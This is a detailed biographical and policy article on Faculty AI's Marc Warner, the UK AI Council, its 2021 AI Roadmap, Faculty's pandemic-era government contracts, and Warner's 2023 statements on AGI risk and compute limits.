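# Marc Warner of Faculty AI: the UK AI Council, advisory roles and public positions on AI risk

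## Marc Warner, Faculty and the founding of the AI Council, 2017 to 2020

Marc Warner is a physicist who co-founded Faculty, a London artificial intelligence (AI) company, and ran it as chief executive. From 2019 to 2023 he sat on the AI Council, a committee of independent experts that advised the UK government on AI. He has been chief technology officer of the consulting firm Accenture since March 2026, when Faculty became part of it. Over those years he publicly argued for caution about the most powerful AI systems, both as the head of a company that sells AI and as a government adviser.

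A few terms recur in his statements and the related policy documents. Narrow AI is built for one kind of task; the BBC's *Powerful artificial intelligence ban possible, government adviser warns* gives the examples of translating text and searching medical images for cancers. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many uses. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

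### From quantum physics to Faculty

Warner has a physics degree from Imperial College London and a PhD in quantum computing, which won the Stoneham Prize. He then went to Harvard as a Marie Curie Fellow in physics and specialised in quantum sensing, according to Gresham College's *Dr Marc Warner*.

Warner co-founded ASI Data Science, which had been renamed Faculty by May 2019. According to a speaker biography for a 2018 conference, O'Reilly's *Fireside chat with Marc Warner and Louis Barson*, the company started as a small fellowship scheme and within two years had more than 50 employees and a business in software, training, projects and advice. The biography also credits Warner with leading over 50 data science projects, for clients including EasyJet, Siemens, the UK government and the NHS.

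The other speaker at that 2018 event was Louis Barson, a civil servant whose team at the business department had led the work on AI policy that produced the government's 2018 deal with the industry and a new Office for AI. Warner also advised the government through the Digital Economic Advisory Council. He was therefore already a supplier to government and familiar to its AI officials before he joined the AI Council.

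### Where the Council came from

The Council began as a recommendation in a review of the AI industry by Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, chief executive of BenevolentTech. The UK government (2017) published the review on 15 October that year. *Recommendations of the review* (UK government, 2017) lists 18 proposals, most of them on data, skills and research. One, under the heading of support for the uptake of AI, called for government to set up a UK AI Council "to help coordinate and grow AI in the UK".

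Ministers adopted the idea in the AI Sector Deal of 26 April 2018. More than 50 businesses and organisations contributed to the deal, which the UK government (2018) valued at £1 billion, including almost £300 million of new private investment and more than £300 million of newly allocated public money for research. The Council was to have a firmer role at this stage. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that it would bring together leading figures from business and academia, with ministers represented, to "oversee implementation" of the deal. Matt Hancock, then Digital Secretary, confirmed Tabitha Goldstaub as chair of what the UK government called "a new industry body". Goldstaub had co-founded CognitionX, an online platform that connected companies with AI experts.

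The UK government announced the full membership on 16 May 2019. *Leading experts appointed to AI Council to supercharge the UK's artificial intelligence* lists 21 people besides Goldstaub, including Warner as chief executive of Faculty. Other members from business included Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, Chris Bishop of Microsoft, Ann Cairns of Mastercard and Paul Clarke of the online grocer Ocado. Hall was also a member, as were Adrian Smith of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science, and Mark Walport, head of the public research funder UKRI. The announcement covered growth, adoption and ethical use, and its examples of AI were narrow, such as predicting demand for groceries and detecting fraud.

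### What the Council could and could not do

"Non-statutory" means no Act of Parliament created the Council. It could advise, publish reports and bring people together, but it had no legal power to make rules or compel a company to hand over information. Ministers could close it without asking Parliament, as they did in 2023.

Nor did the oversight role in the Sector Deal survive into the AI Council terms of reference, which ministers in the business and digital departments approved. These gave the Council five tasks:

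- to keep up a dialogue between industry, academia and government;
- to advise government on priorities, opportunities and challenges for the responsible adoption of AI;
- to share research expertise;
- to scan the horizon for new technologies and their impact;
- to work on public perception and raise the profile of the government's AI programme.

The Council could consider risk under "challenges" or "impact", but none of its tasks was specifically about safety. Ministers were to attend at least once a year, as visitors. The Council's main leverage over government was a requirement that the relevant department respond to any recommendation at the next Council meeting, though officials could reject the recommendation.

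Members served in a personal and voluntary capacity and did not represent their employers. Terms lasted up to three years, and members were generally expected to serve no more than two. They were expected to commit about two days a quarter. A small secretariat of civil servants from the Office for AI arranged the meetings and took the minutes.

The Council's rules on interests mattered for Warner because his company sold AI services to the state. Members had to follow the Seven Principles of Public Life, the general code for holders of public office in the UK, which says they "must declare and resolve any interests and relationships". They could not use information from the Council for personal gain, or use the Council "to promote their private interests" or those of connected firms. However, the terms of reference did not set up a public register of members' interests or stop members' companies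 from bidding for government work.

Under the Council's rules, published summaries of meetings left out who had said what unless a conflict of interest had to be recorded, so readers cannot tell from them which of the Council's opinions Warner argued for or against. Members who spoke to the media in a personal or professional capacity, and were identified as members, had to make clear that their views were not necessarily the Council's. An opinion Warner gave in an interview is therefore his own unless the Council also published it.

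### The first meeting and the "Skynet" talk

The Council first met on 9 September 2019 at Church House in Westminster. Warner was one of 16 members who attended, while six others, including Suleyman and Bishop, sent apologies. Goldstaub spoke of helping with large national problems such as climate change and inequality. According to the minutes (AI Council, 2019), the Council agreed on three near-term themes: data, skills, and "narrative and perception". Officials had drawn these up from individual conversations with members over the summer.

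Health became the aim that would unify the three themes because, according to the minutes, there was "a significant pull from Government" towards that sector. On data, members discussed "data trusts", frameworks for sharing data between organisations on agreed terms. They also discussed the need of UK start-ups and universities for easier access to government datasets, such as those on health and education. Neil Lawrence, a machine learning professor, and Martin Tisné of the philanthropic organisation Luminate took on the data working group. Hall took on skills, and members discussed attracting talent from abroad and training more people at home.

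No one yet led the work on narrative and perception. Members wanted an open conversation with the public about the effects of AI, moving it "away from the extremes" and towards a more balanced account. Their notes for this work included positive news stories and a better understanding of what AI could and could not yet do. They seem to have worried that frightening or inflated stories would hold back adoption. *AI Council*, a later UK government description of the Council, referred more bluntly to "tackling negative perceptions" to boost confidence in the technology.

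Warner gave a talk about AI going wrong at around the same time. The London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' *Making sure Skynet behaves itself* (2019) lists the talk under 2 September, a week before the Council met. (Skynet is the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.) The listing is the only evidence for the date, and the biography beside it raises some doubt, because it mentions Warner's place on the Digital Economic Advisory Council but not his appointment to the AI Council in May. The biography may have been out of date, or he may have given the talk earlier in the year.

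According to the institute's abstract, machine learning algorithms are taking over ever more critical decisions and can fail in ways that nobody expected, with devastating consequences. It argues that because one failure can set off others, safety needs managing both in individual systems and collectively, across the many systems that depend on one another. Warner drew his conclusions from Faculty's own research, and the abstract promises a way through the "vacuous bullshit" about the future of AI.

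Despite the title, this was mostly an argument about systems already in use or close to it, and the abstract does not mention AGI. It is compatible with the Council's wish for less extreme talk, since Warner also wanted to clear away the hype. But the Council wanted to improve public perception so that people would adopt AI, while Warner focused on the engineering and management that would make AI deserve their trust. Safety was not among the themes the Council chose a week later.

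### Political links and pandemic contracts

Faculty's ties to the people around Boris Johnson drew press attention in the spring of 2020. Dominic Cummings, by then Johnson's senior aide, had hired the company in 2016 to help Vote Leave, the campaign to take Britain out of the European Union. The company then traded as Advanced Skills Initiative, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Brexit-Related Firm Wins Government Contracts Related to AI and Data Mining*. Warner's brother Ben, also a data scientist, was the architect of Vote Leave's data and marketing strategy, according to his LSE biography. Ben Warner later modelled the 2019 general election and became the Prime Minister's chief adviser on digital and data. Both brothers attended meetings of SAGE, the group of scientists that advised ministers on the pandemic. Marc Warner, who acknowledged his attendance that spring, went as an observer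 for NHSX, the unit in charge of digital technology in the NHS.

In May 2020 The New European, citing a Guardian investigation, reported that Faculty had won seven government contracts in 18 months, worth more than £280,000. One was a £250,000 review of AI adoption across government for the digital department, one of the AI Council's two parent departments. The article also reported that Lord Agnew, a Conservative minister who oversaw the Government Digital Service, held £90,000 of shares in Faculty. The contract total greatly understated Faculty's government work that year because the largest pandemic contracts were not yet public.

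Labour MPs raised the matter in Parliament on 11 June. Tan Dhesi alleged that Conservative donors and ministers held shares in, or had close links to, many of the firms winning pandemic work, and asked for details of the negotiations. Penny Mordaunt, the Paymaster General, replied that the government had not suspended procurement rules. She added that if Dhesi meant a colleague in the House of Lords, the Cabinet Office had confirmed "no breaches of rules", according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2020). Lilian Greenwood then named Agnew and Faculty, and asked the government to publish what services Faculty would provide and whether Agnew had taken part in any negotiations. Amanda Milling, the minister answering, referred her to Mordaunt's reply and gave neither detail, according to Parallel Parliament's record of the same day.

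Written questions achieved a little more. Lord Greenhalgh, answering for the housing ministry on 27 July, promised an amended contract that would state the purpose of Faculty's work there. Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government* (2020) also records him confirming that nobody had carried out a cost-benefit analysis and defending the choice of supplier as the result of "a robust selection process".

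Faculty's most contentious work was for the NHS. NHSX hired Faculty in February 2020 to support its AI Lab and soon moved the company to the NHS Covid-19 Data Store, which pooled health data to guide the national response and also involved Palantir, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The government released the contracts in June, hours before the news site openDemocracy and the legal campaign group Foxglove were due to begin court proceedings over them. According to Digital Health's *Cabinet minister owned £90,000 shares in Faculty at time of NHSX contract* (2020), openDemocracy reported that the original terms let Faculty and Palantir train their technology on NHS data and profit from it. Government lawyers said a later amendment to Faculty's contract had resolved the issue, but the government did not release the details.

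In November the National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending for Parliament, reported on pandemic procurement. Three of the 20 contracts it examined closely were Faculty's. The table also includes the February contract, which was outside that sample. The table's values and dates come from official notices on Contracts Finder (2020), a copy of a notice held by the data firm Tussell (2020), and the Press Association's summary in LBC's *Deals examined by National Audit Office as part of coronavirus contracts probe* (2020).

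| Buyer | Work | Value | Period in 2020 | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHSX | Strategic support to the AI Lab | £930,000 | 13 February to 3 August | Outside the sample |
| NHSX | Professional services for the AI Lab | £2,331,398 | 1 April to 30 September | Buyer considered conflicts of interest and identified none; no record of why it chose Faculty |
| Housing ministry | Data scientists for the Covid-19 response | £400,000 | 16 April to 16 July | No record that the buyer considered conflicts |
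| Business department | Analytics | £264,000 | Awarded by 31 July | No record that the buyer considered conflicts |

The four total about £3.9 million. The notice for the largest appeared on 3 September, five months after work began, although official guidance recommended publication within 90 days.

The National Audit Office criticised the awarding bodies for poor records but found nothing improper in Agnew's conduct. He had declared his shares, and the departments had bought directly through G-Cloud, an existing framework of suppliers, so the contracts did not need review by the Cabinet Office or the Treasury, where he was a minister. The audit, as quoted by UKAuthority, said he therefore "would not be involved", and the auditors saw no evidence that he had been. He gave up the shares on 23 August 2020. The auditors chose contracts that already looked risky, so their sample is limited evidence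 about procurement in general (National Audit Office, *Investigation into government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic*, 2020). Julia Lopez, a Cabinet Office minister, said that the government had needed to buy with extreme urgency and made "no apology for that".

Neither the two MPs nor the auditors accused Warner of wrongdoing, and they did not ask about his seat on the AI Council. But the Council was also advising on the pandemic. The UK government later credited it with "highlighting the immediate needs of the AI startup ecosystem" and with gathering information that shaped support for technology companies. Several members ran or had founded such companies, and the terms of reference left it to members to declare their own interests.

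## The AI Roadmap of January 2021 and what government did with it

The Covid-19 pandemic interrupted the Council's work on data, skills and public perception. At the end of March 2020 members paused their three working groups and began weekly meetings on the crisis, according to the UK AI Council's *Covid-19* (2020). When they returned to longer-term business on 11 June, they discussed the government's research strategy, a House of Commons inquiry into a proposed new funding agency, and the economic recovery. In each discussion members said they needed a vision of their own, and they agreed to write one, with a "Roadmap" setting out what it would require, according to the UK AI Council's minutes of 11 June 2020. Officials reminded them that the government's priorities were jobs, growth, inequality and "levelling up", its policy of helping poorer regions catch up.

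Members discussed the draft again on 17 September 2020. According to the UK AI Council's minutes, they considered how to make their recommendations last and whether to concentrate on areas that had received less government support. The public research funder UKRI was preparing its own review of AI, and the two bodies had worked to align their messages. The Council's minutes of 3 December 2020 record that Tabitha Goldstaub, the chair, reported over 50 meetings with people in the field and told members that the unpublished document was already influencing policy. This was the Council's own assessment, though the Business Secretary, Alok Sharma, attended the meeting and thanked members for their advice.

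The UK AI Council published its *AI Roadmap* on 6 January 2021. The report lists 20 Council members and presents its recommendations as the views of the Council and more than 100 other experts, some of whom had answered an open call for help in October 2019. The named contributors include Demis Hassabis of DeepMind; Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser; and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist well known for warning about the control of advanced AI. The list does not show what any of them advised.

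### Two messages and 16 recommendations

The Council first advised government to "double down" on what it had already funded. The UK Government's *Achievements under the AI Sector Deal* (2021) lists 16 doctoral training centres that were to produce 1,000 PhDs over five years, £46 million for research fellowships and up to 2,500 places on conversion courses for graduates of other subjects. The Council also advised government to stay adaptable and plan for the next 10 to 50 years, because the science was moving quickly. Both recommendations led to its central request, a national AI strategy with investment that would grow for a decade or more.

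The 16 recommendations fall under four pillars.

| Pillar | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Research, development and innovation | 1. Increase public investment and attract talent from abroad. 2. Make the Alan Turing Institute truly national, with long-term funding. 3. Build AI into research "moonshots". |
| Skills and diversity | 4. Commit to a ten-year programme of advanced skills. 5. Measure diversity and act on the results. 6. Teach everyone the basics of AI and data. |
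| Data, infrastructure and public trust | 7. Widen access to data. 8. Lead on standards for governing data. 9. Open automated decisions to public scrutiny. 10. Position the UK among the major AI nations. |
| National, cross-sector adoption | 11. Make businesses more confident buyers. 12. Support AI start-ups. 13. Invest in AI for the public sector and buy it intelligently. 14. Use AI to cut carbon emissions. 15. Use it in defence and security. 16. Use it in healthcare. |

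The Council complained that the Turing Institute's original membership model had inadvertently shut out excellent research teams elsewhere in the UK. It suggested turning the institute into the headquarters of a national network of physical or virtual centres, which would also train apprentices and retrain workers in the regions. In return, the institute would get assured public funding.

The skills programme was to cover fellowships, PhDs, master's courses and master's-level apprenticeships. The Council thought unmet demand justified five to ten times as many places as the 2017 review of the industry had proposed. It also suggested an online academy for teachers and adult learners, and tax relief for companies that retrained their staff.

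Moonshots are high-risk research programmes, each aimed at a single hard goal and modelled on the work of the American defence research agency ARPA. The government had already said it wanted some. The Council's ideas included better materials for storing renewable energy and a national programme of "digital twins", virtual models of real buildings, systems or institutions. Computer Weekly's *AI Council advises government to do artificial intelligence moonshots* led on the moonshot proposal and otherwise mostly summarised the report.

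The main worry for start-ups was funding at series B and beyond, when a company has a product and needs to grow. AI companies that could not find this funding in Britain struggled to stay under UK ownership. The Council wanted government to consider more funding through the state-owned British Business Bank, or direct public investment in companies whose work served its priorities.

The Council meant public procurement to help the same companies, since departments that bought more AI would create a market for British research. Officials would need training to judge what they were buying, and a central place to look up AI projects across government. The Council also warned that automating public services put the rights of the poorest people especially at risk. It therefore wanted independent ethics committees to consider the social and economic effects.

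The Council cited Germany's €3.1 billion and France's €1.5 billion for their national AI strategies, but it gave no total cost for its own proposals and left ministers to decide which should come first. It is therefore hard to say what full adoption of many of the 16 recommendations would have looked like.

### The Public Interest Data Bill

The Council's most ambitious idea for governance was a new law. The Council reasoned that technology companies make money from data about large groups of people, while the law mostly protects people individually, for example by requiring each person's consent. Someone who consents to the use of their own data can still be harmed by a decision that an algorithm bases on everyone else's. The Council wanted to keep individual rights and add collective forms of accountability.

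A Public Interest Data Bill could do this through three tenets:

- clear transparency about automated decisions, including the purposes of an algorithm, the data behind it and its effects;
- a right for the public to give meaningful input, for instance when an organisation assesses the impact of an algorithm;
- the ability to enforce sanctions.

The Council also wanted existing regulators to have the capacity and skill to deal with AI in fields such as labour, environmental and criminal law. Enforceable sanctions would have made the bill much stronger than a code of ethics, but the Council proposed it tentatively. It offered the bill as "one example" of a way to increase accountability, did not draft any clauses or say who would impose the penalties, and left the bill out of its 16 numbered recommendations. In the ninth, the Council asked only that the UK find ways to open automated decisions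 to public scrutiny.

Alongside the bill, the Council suggested that government commission an independent entity to recommend the next steps in governing AI. Its work would include risk and impact assessments, principles of best practice, ethical processes and the institutions needed to keep public trust. The Council did not propose that the entity license AI systems or inspect the companies building them.

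### What the Council meant by safety

The Roadmap often uses the word "safe", usually next to words such as "ethical", "secure" and "trustworthy". One of its suggested moonshots was to develop methods for "safe, ethical, explainable and reproducible AI". The Council also described testing in stages. Developers would try an application on a digital twin with synthetic data, then in a "living lab", a physical setting simpler than the real world, before releasing it to the public.

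The AI Roadmap discussed the harms of unfair or unaccountable decisions, misuse of personal data, cyber-attacks and unreliable products. The Council wanted to prevent these largely to encourage adoption, since people would not accept AI they did not trust. It also wanted schools to protect children from both "over-persuasive hype" and "misplaced fear", which echoes its early concern with public perception.

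A word search of the report finds no use of "AGI", "artificial general intelligence", "superintelligence" or "extinction". The Council did not discuss AGI even when looking 50 years ahead. Its examples of future kinds of AI were systems that learn from small amounts of data and devices that connect to the nervous system. This was normal for writing on AI policy in 2020, and the government had asked for help with growth and recovery. The omission is still notable because Russell and Hassabis had contributed to the report.

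### Warner's part, and members' interests

Warner appears in the Roadmap only in the list of members, as chief executive of Faculty. He attended the meetings of June, September and December 2020 at which the Council planned and discussed the report, but the minutes do not attribute any remark about it to him. Since he had the chance to shape the text and belonged to the body that issued it, it would be reasonable to hold him to its general direction, as one of 20 members. The published record does not show whether he wrote any of it, pressed for the data bill, or argued unsuccessfully for a discussion of AGI. The emphasis on reliable systems fits his 2019 talk on how AI fails, but so many members had reason to care about reliability that the emphasis is not evidence of his influence.

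Several recommendations would have helped members' own organisations. Faculty, already a supplier to government and the NHS, stood to gain from more public spending on AI, more confident buyers, support for AI suppliers and a larger health programme. The Council requested long-term funding for the Turing, which Adrian Smith ran, although he missed all three of those 2020 meetings. Alice Bentinck had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which backs new companies. The professors on the Council worked at universities that would receive money for fellowships and PhDs.

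Some overlap was unavoidable because ministers had chosen members for their positions in the field. The Roadmap gives members' job titles, so an informed reader could work out the connections, but it has no statement of interests and does not identify which recommendations affected members' own work. Some proposals did not suit suppliers, since public scrutiny, ethics committees and sanctions would have added to the costs of a company like Faculty.

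### From the Roadmap to the National AI Strategy

Ministers gave a cautious first formal response to the Roadmap on 22 February 2021, when they replied to the House of Lords committee on AI, which had also asked for a national strategy. In the UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), they promised to work with the Council "to embed the recommendations" of the Roadmap, but the document describes those recommendations, including the one for a strategy, as still under consideration.

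Within three weeks, on 11 March, the Digital Secretary, Oliver Dowden, told members that the government would publish a strategy that year and that they would have a leading role in informing it (UK AI Council minutes, 11 March 2021). Members then ran round tables (UK AI Council minutes, 18 May 2021) and, with the Turing's help, surveyed people working in AI. The survey drew over 400 responses (UK AI Council minutes, 9 September 2021).

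The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) appeared later that September. Ministers credited the Roadmap with "a valuable set of recommendations" and cited the survey as evidence, including its finding that 72% of respondents wanted government to build buyers' confidence and capability. The respondents came from the AI community, and many were presumably sellers. In a commentary, the University of Birmingham (2021) called the strategy "reassuringly familiar" after the earlier reports.

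On AGI, however, the Strategy went well beyond the Roadmap. Ministers said that their first concern was the economic and social effect of existing systems. They added that worry about AI whose goals do not match those of people was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". The government, they wrote, took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. They made three commitments:

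- to set up horizon-scanning within six months, so that government would know more about AI safety;
- to have the Office for AI coordinate the assessment of long-term risks across departments, including whether government had enough technical expertise;
- to work with defence and security officials and leading researchers on preventing catastrophic risks.

These were plans to study the problem. They placed no duties on companies developing advanced AI and had no budget of their own. But they put AGI into official UK policy more than a year before ChatGPT made it a common subject of political debate.

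It is unclear who was responsible for the passages. The minutes of the Council's three meetings between March and September 2021, all of which Warner attended, do not mention AGI. The Strategy does not name Warner, and it names Faculty once, for helping the NHS build a system that forecast Covid-19 admissions and the need for beds up to three weeks ahead.

### What survived

Ministers adopted the Council's main request by publishing a ten-year strategy. Their treatment of the individual proposals was more mixed.

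The Strategy gave the Turing the role the Council wanted, making it the hub of a planned network of regional research centres under a new national programme run by UKRI. It did not promise the Turing long-term funding. On skills, the government continued its fellowships, PhDs and conversion courses and added short bootcamps for adults. It did not take up the ten-year commitment, the five- to tenfold expansion or the online academy.

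The Roadmap's proposals for start-ups fared somewhat better. The government acknowledged the Council's point about later-stage funding and promised to report on the problem by autumn 2022. It had also launched a £375 million fund to invest alongside private backers in fast-growing innovative companies, in AI and other fields. On moonshots, ministers introduced a bill in March 2021 to create the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which would fund high-risk science. The Council deserves little credit for the agency, which was already under discussion when members decided to write the Roadmap.

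The AI Strategy does not mention the Public Interest Data Bill. It included a weaker form of part of the Bill's first tenet, as work on a standard for how public bodies disclose their use of algorithms, and the government was consulting on whether to make such disclosure compulsory. This work had other origins, because ministers had promised in their National Data Strategy of September 2020 to look at algorithmic transparency. The AI Strategy gave the public no right to be heard on automated decisions and proposed no new sanctions. Ministers asked their own Office for AI, rather than an independent entity, to recommend the next steps in governance in a white paper due in early 2022.

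In June 2025 Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Bill, a major bill that changed how people, businesses and public services can obtain, share and use data. It did more to meet the Roadmap's request for better access to data than its request for public control. The Center for Data Innovation's *Government Stands Firm on AI and Copyright as Much-Needed Data Bill Passes* (2025) welcomed the bill as a long-overdue framework for innovation. During the debates, one peer objected that it let ministers appoint key members of the data protection regulator, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*. The peer feared that this would compromise the regulator's independence, particularly in cases involving AI companies with close ties to government.

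## Foundation models, a possible ban on AGI and the end of the Council, 2022 to June 2023

A year after the National AI Strategy, the Council was mostly discussing regulation. On 27 September 2022 officials described plans for a decentralised system without a new AI law. Members supported the approach but wanted to know how risk would be measured, according to minutes from the AI Council (2022). Warner sent apologies. The minutes do not mention language models, but within three months the Council told ministers that the UK had fallen behind in them and that this left it vulnerable.

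### The memo of December 2022

A large language model (LLM) is a foundation model that learns from text and can summarise it, answer questions about it and write more. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, made the technology famous. In December the Council urged the government to build "national and sovereign capability" in LLMs. *The UK Large Language Models opportunity* (AI Council, 2022), a draft memo, sets out the Council's reasoning. Neil Lawrence's research group at Cambridge describes it as a letter to the Science Minister.

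The Council worried most about dependence on other countries. American and Chinese companies led investment in LLMs, while British start-ups lacked long-term capital and British academics lacked computing power. The Council thought that other AI methods could develop across many institutions, but LLMs needed a critical mass of money and expertise. If the government did nothing, overseas companies would control a technology that British public services and security agencies might come to need.

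Members also said that LLMs could reproduce biases, present false information or mislead people into thinking they were talking to a person, and that hostile states were probably already using them for disinformation. The Council thought new threats within two to five years might include models that find weaknesses in software and write code to exploit them, or that help to identify undercover agents. Its remedy was for Britain to have a powerful model of its own, and it did not suggest any limit on how powerful such models should become.

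The draft memo contained no budget. The Council asked government to work with industry and academia on a plan, to become an early customer for existing LLMs, and to use public contracts to build up private suppliers. It wanted some of this work to involve "British founded, headquartered and owned applied AI specialist companies", a description that fitted Faculty well. The memo names no authors and includes no statement of members' interests, so Warner's part in it is unknown.

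Faculty argued for much the same policy in its own name. On 13 March 2023 Tom Nixon, its director of government practice, spoke to the all-party parliamentary group on AI, an informal group of MPs and peers. According to the Big Innovation Centre's *Big Brother or Big Benefit?* (2023), he said that Faculty strongly supported a sovereign LLM, which could be trained on the national archives, the British Library and scientific publications. He said that government could use it for sensitive work and that Britain could export "trustworthy" models. No record has been found of Warner himself giving evidence to Parliament. Two other Council members, Wendy Hall and Adrian Joseph of BT, had appeared before a Commons inquiry in February, as the Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) records.

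### The foundation models paper of April 2023

Warner did take part in the Council's next paper. *The UK foundation models opportunity* (Lawrence, Goldstaub and colleagues, 2023) names Lawrence as the leader of the subgroup behind it and Goldstaub, Hall, Nick Jennings and Warner as his collaborators, but does not specify who wrote which part. The subgroup drew on consultations with the AI community in March, the month the government announced a taskforce on foundation models.

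The subgroup gave two pieces of advice. Government should carry on with the general work of the AI Roadmap and the National AI Strategy, on skills, research, regulation and public trust. It should also set up a national capability in foundation models, with seven functions:

- testing what the models can do and where they fail;
- building responsible practices into their development;
- helping British companies grow, partly through public contracts;
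- encouraging adoption where society needs it, with guardrails;
- giving researchers, businesses and the public sector shared infrastructure;
- working with other countries;
- securing access to the most advanced systems for national security.

This was broader than the December memo. Lawrence and colleagues thought government could own some of the technology, get access to some through private partners and develop some with allies, so a sovereign model was no longer the centre of the plan.

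The most developed proposal was for an AI "proving ground", based on the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which the United States founded in 1915 out of concern that it was losing its lead in aviation. By the Second World War, NACA was testing each new aircraft in wind tunnels and in flight before deployment, and working with manufacturers on the faults that pilots found. It did not build aircraft for sale or service, and it became a trusted authority on standards. The subgroup wanted an equivalent for foundation models, with senior scientists and good facilities, where companies and officials would work with researchers on problems that came up in use. It did not propose requiring developers to submit their models or giving the proving ground the power to stop a release.

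Like the Roadmap, the paper did not discuss AGI. The subgroup wrote that foundation models "do not display the type of intelligence expected from humans", but it also told government to prepare for possible "rapid discontinuities in AI capabilities". Warner was a named collaborator, so it is fair to associate him with the call for independent testing. The paper contains nothing like his later remarks about compute limits and a ban.

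On 26 April Warner attended a Council meeting with Viscount Camrose, the new Minister for AI. They mainly discussed the March 2023 white paper, in which the government proposed to regulate AI through existing regulators with some central coordination. Members spoke to Camrose about data, intellectual property, international work and the proposed central functions. They also stressed public trust and wanted a framework that was detailed but able to grow, according to minutes from the AI Council (2023). Officials then reported that the Foundation Model Taskforce would have an initial £100 million, and members supported it. The minutes do not attribute these comments to individuals, and they do not mention AGI or a ban.

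### The extinction statement and the BBC interview

Warner's more severe public warnings came about five weeks later. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact.

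The list of signatories under the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* includes Warner, as chief executive of Faculty, and Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer of Google DeepMind and a fellow member of the Council. The statement was a single sentence, kept short so that people who disagreed about much else could sign it. It gave no probability of extinction and recommended no policy. Warner's signature therefore shows that he took the risk seriously, but his views on what to do about it come from his BBC interview that week.

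Warner told the BBC that narrow AI could be regulated like existing technology, but that AGI needed different rules because developers were aiming for systems "as smart or smarter than a human" at essentially every task.

Warner based his argument for caution on the view that humanity owes its position on Earth mainly to intelligence. If people built things that matched or exceeded their own intelligence, he said, nobody could give "a good scientific justification of why that should be safe". He treated the lack of a justification as itself a reason for care, without concluding that disaster was certain. This argument puts the burden of proof on those who want to build AGI.

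Warner said AGI needed strong transparency and audit requirements, and more safety technology inside the systems. "At the very least", there should be strong limits on the compute developers could use. He said people might at some point decide that "enough is enough" and ban algorithms above a certain complexity or amount of compute. Governments, not technology companies, should make that decision, he said, and "sensible decisions" on AGI would be needed in the next six months to a year.

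So he demanded audits and compute limits, but he did not call for an immediate ban and suggested only that one might follow. ChatGPT could already do too many kinds of task to fit the usual description of narrow AI, but it was not as capable as a person at essentially every task. It is unclear from the interview which rules should apply to such a model, or what evidence would persuade Warner that a more capable one was safe.

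The BBC introduced Warner as a member of the government's AI Council, and its headline called him a "government adviser". Under the Council's rules his opinions were personal, and none of its published advice went as far as he did. Faculty also attended a meeting in Downing Street that week with the Technology Secretary, Chloe Smith. The UK government's *Technology Secretary holds roundtable with leading AI innovators* lists Simon Proffitt as the company's representative and does not list Warner. The discussion covered guardrails, Britain's role in global regulation, open data, access to capital and the need to regulate proportionately.

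### Objections and commercial interests

Some critics thought that talk of AGI distracted from harms already happening, such as bias in recruitment software and facial recognition. Warner replied that this was like asking whether people wanted cars or aeroplanes to be safe, and told the BBC that he wanted both.

It is a good answer to anyone who thinks the two aims conflict in principle, but ministers and regulators have limited time. One of Warner's collaborators thought they were focusing on the wrong issues. On 6 June Lawrence (2023) wrote to Smith to warn against "being drawn into simplistic narratives around existential threats". He wanted government to pursue practical measures already under way, including the Online Safety Bill, a bill on digital markets and a standard for disclosing how public bodies use algorithms.

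The letter does not mention Warner, and the two men agreed on some points. Lawrence wanted to strengthen existing regulators, which is close to what Warner recommended for narrow AI, and he accepted the need to watch for new problems. They differed over whether the prospect of AGI already called for separate rules. Warner and Ibrahim signed the extinction statement and Lawrence warned ministers a week later, so the Council's members had no common view on the subject.

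Another objection was that heavy regulation would drive away investors and stifle innovation. Warner thought Britain could gain a competitive advantage from safety. His "long-term bet" was that AI would need to be safe to be valuable, just as an aeroplane needs working engines. This is an argument for audits and better engineering, because customers will pay for a system they can rely on. It is a weaker argument for a ban, which would leave a company with no product to sell. A British limit might also move the training of large models abroad, a problem not discussed in the interview.

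Faculty had a commercial interest in the outcome. The company told the BBC that it was OpenAI's only technical partner for helping customers put ChatGPT and other OpenAI products safely into their own systems. In April, Faculty's *How can gov safely use large language models* (2023) had advertised a breakfast event on the safe use of LLMs in government, with Warner and Matt Clifford, chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, among the speakers. Stricter requirements could bring Faculty more work, because it sold safe implementation, but a cap on the largest training runs might have restricted OpenAI, whose products Faculty was helping to sell. Warner's commercial interests were therefore mixed and do not by themselves explain his position.

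### How a limit on compute would work

Warner named no figure for a compute limit, but a standard estimate shows what one would involve. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For a typical language model:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from the arithmetic for each parameter and token. Predicting the next token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to change the parameters after the prediction takes about four more. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about:

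6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The EU's AI Act, which was still a proposal when Warner spoke, has a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Above it, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has capabilities great enough to pose "systemic risk", and the developer must meet extra duties on testing, security and reporting serious incidents. The example comes to 63% of the threshold. With the same data, a developer would cross it at about 111 billion parameters; with the same number of parameters, at about 24 trillion tokens. Developers may legally cross this threshold, whereas Warner was considering a limit that nobody would be allowed to exceed.

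If rules were based on compute, a regulator could act before training begins, because a developer can estimate the compute from the planned size of the model and its training data. Officials would also not have to agree on a definition of AGI or decide whether a particular system had reached it.

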